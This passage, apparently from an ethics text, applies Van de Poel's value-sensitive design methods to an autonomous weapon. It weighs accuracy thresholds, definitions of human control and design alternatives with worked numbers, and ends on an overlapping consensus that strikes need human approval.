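Thresholds can exclude a design that many people would prefer to the one that passed, such as one with 899 right strikes and 2 wrong ones. Designers could reduce this problem by setting thresholds only for results that nobody should accept, and then weighing the designs that remain. Someone also has to choose the thresholds, and Van de Poel warns that compromises may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of others.

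If no existing design passes, designers can reconsider what a value requires. They might decide that human control requires a person to choose the particular target but not to approve the strike in its final seconds. Earlier approval would then be acceptable, although it would still need a slightly better link to reach 900 right strikes. Designers should check that the new definition still protects what people cared about, because a loose enough definition would remove any conflict.

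Designers can also look for a new design that avoids the conflict. If jamming makes a 97% link impossible, they could let the weapon attack alone when the link is lost and give the operator better evidence the rest of the time. If the operator then stopped 71% of wrong proposals instead of 60%, the weapon would complete 938 right strikes and carry out 7.9 wrong ones. This design passes only if the machine is as accurate without the link as with it. If it were right only 90% of the time while the link was down, there would be about 20 wrong strikes.

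Better recognition software could meet both thresholds without an operator. In 1,000 attacks, a machine that acted alone and was right 99.2% of the time would carry out 992 right strikes and 8 wrong ones. Thresholds for results therefore do not protect human control. People who value human control for its own sake need a separate requirement, such as a rule that the weapon never attacks a person without approval, or that an operator always has at least 20 seconds and an image from a second source.

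People with different values can agree on such a rule for different reasons. Van de Poel calls this an "overlapping consensus", a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. Asaro and Amodei could both support requiring human approval of each strike, although Amodei might accept a looser rule once proper oversight existed and a machine had passed 373 trials without a failure, the number needed to show 99.2% reliability.
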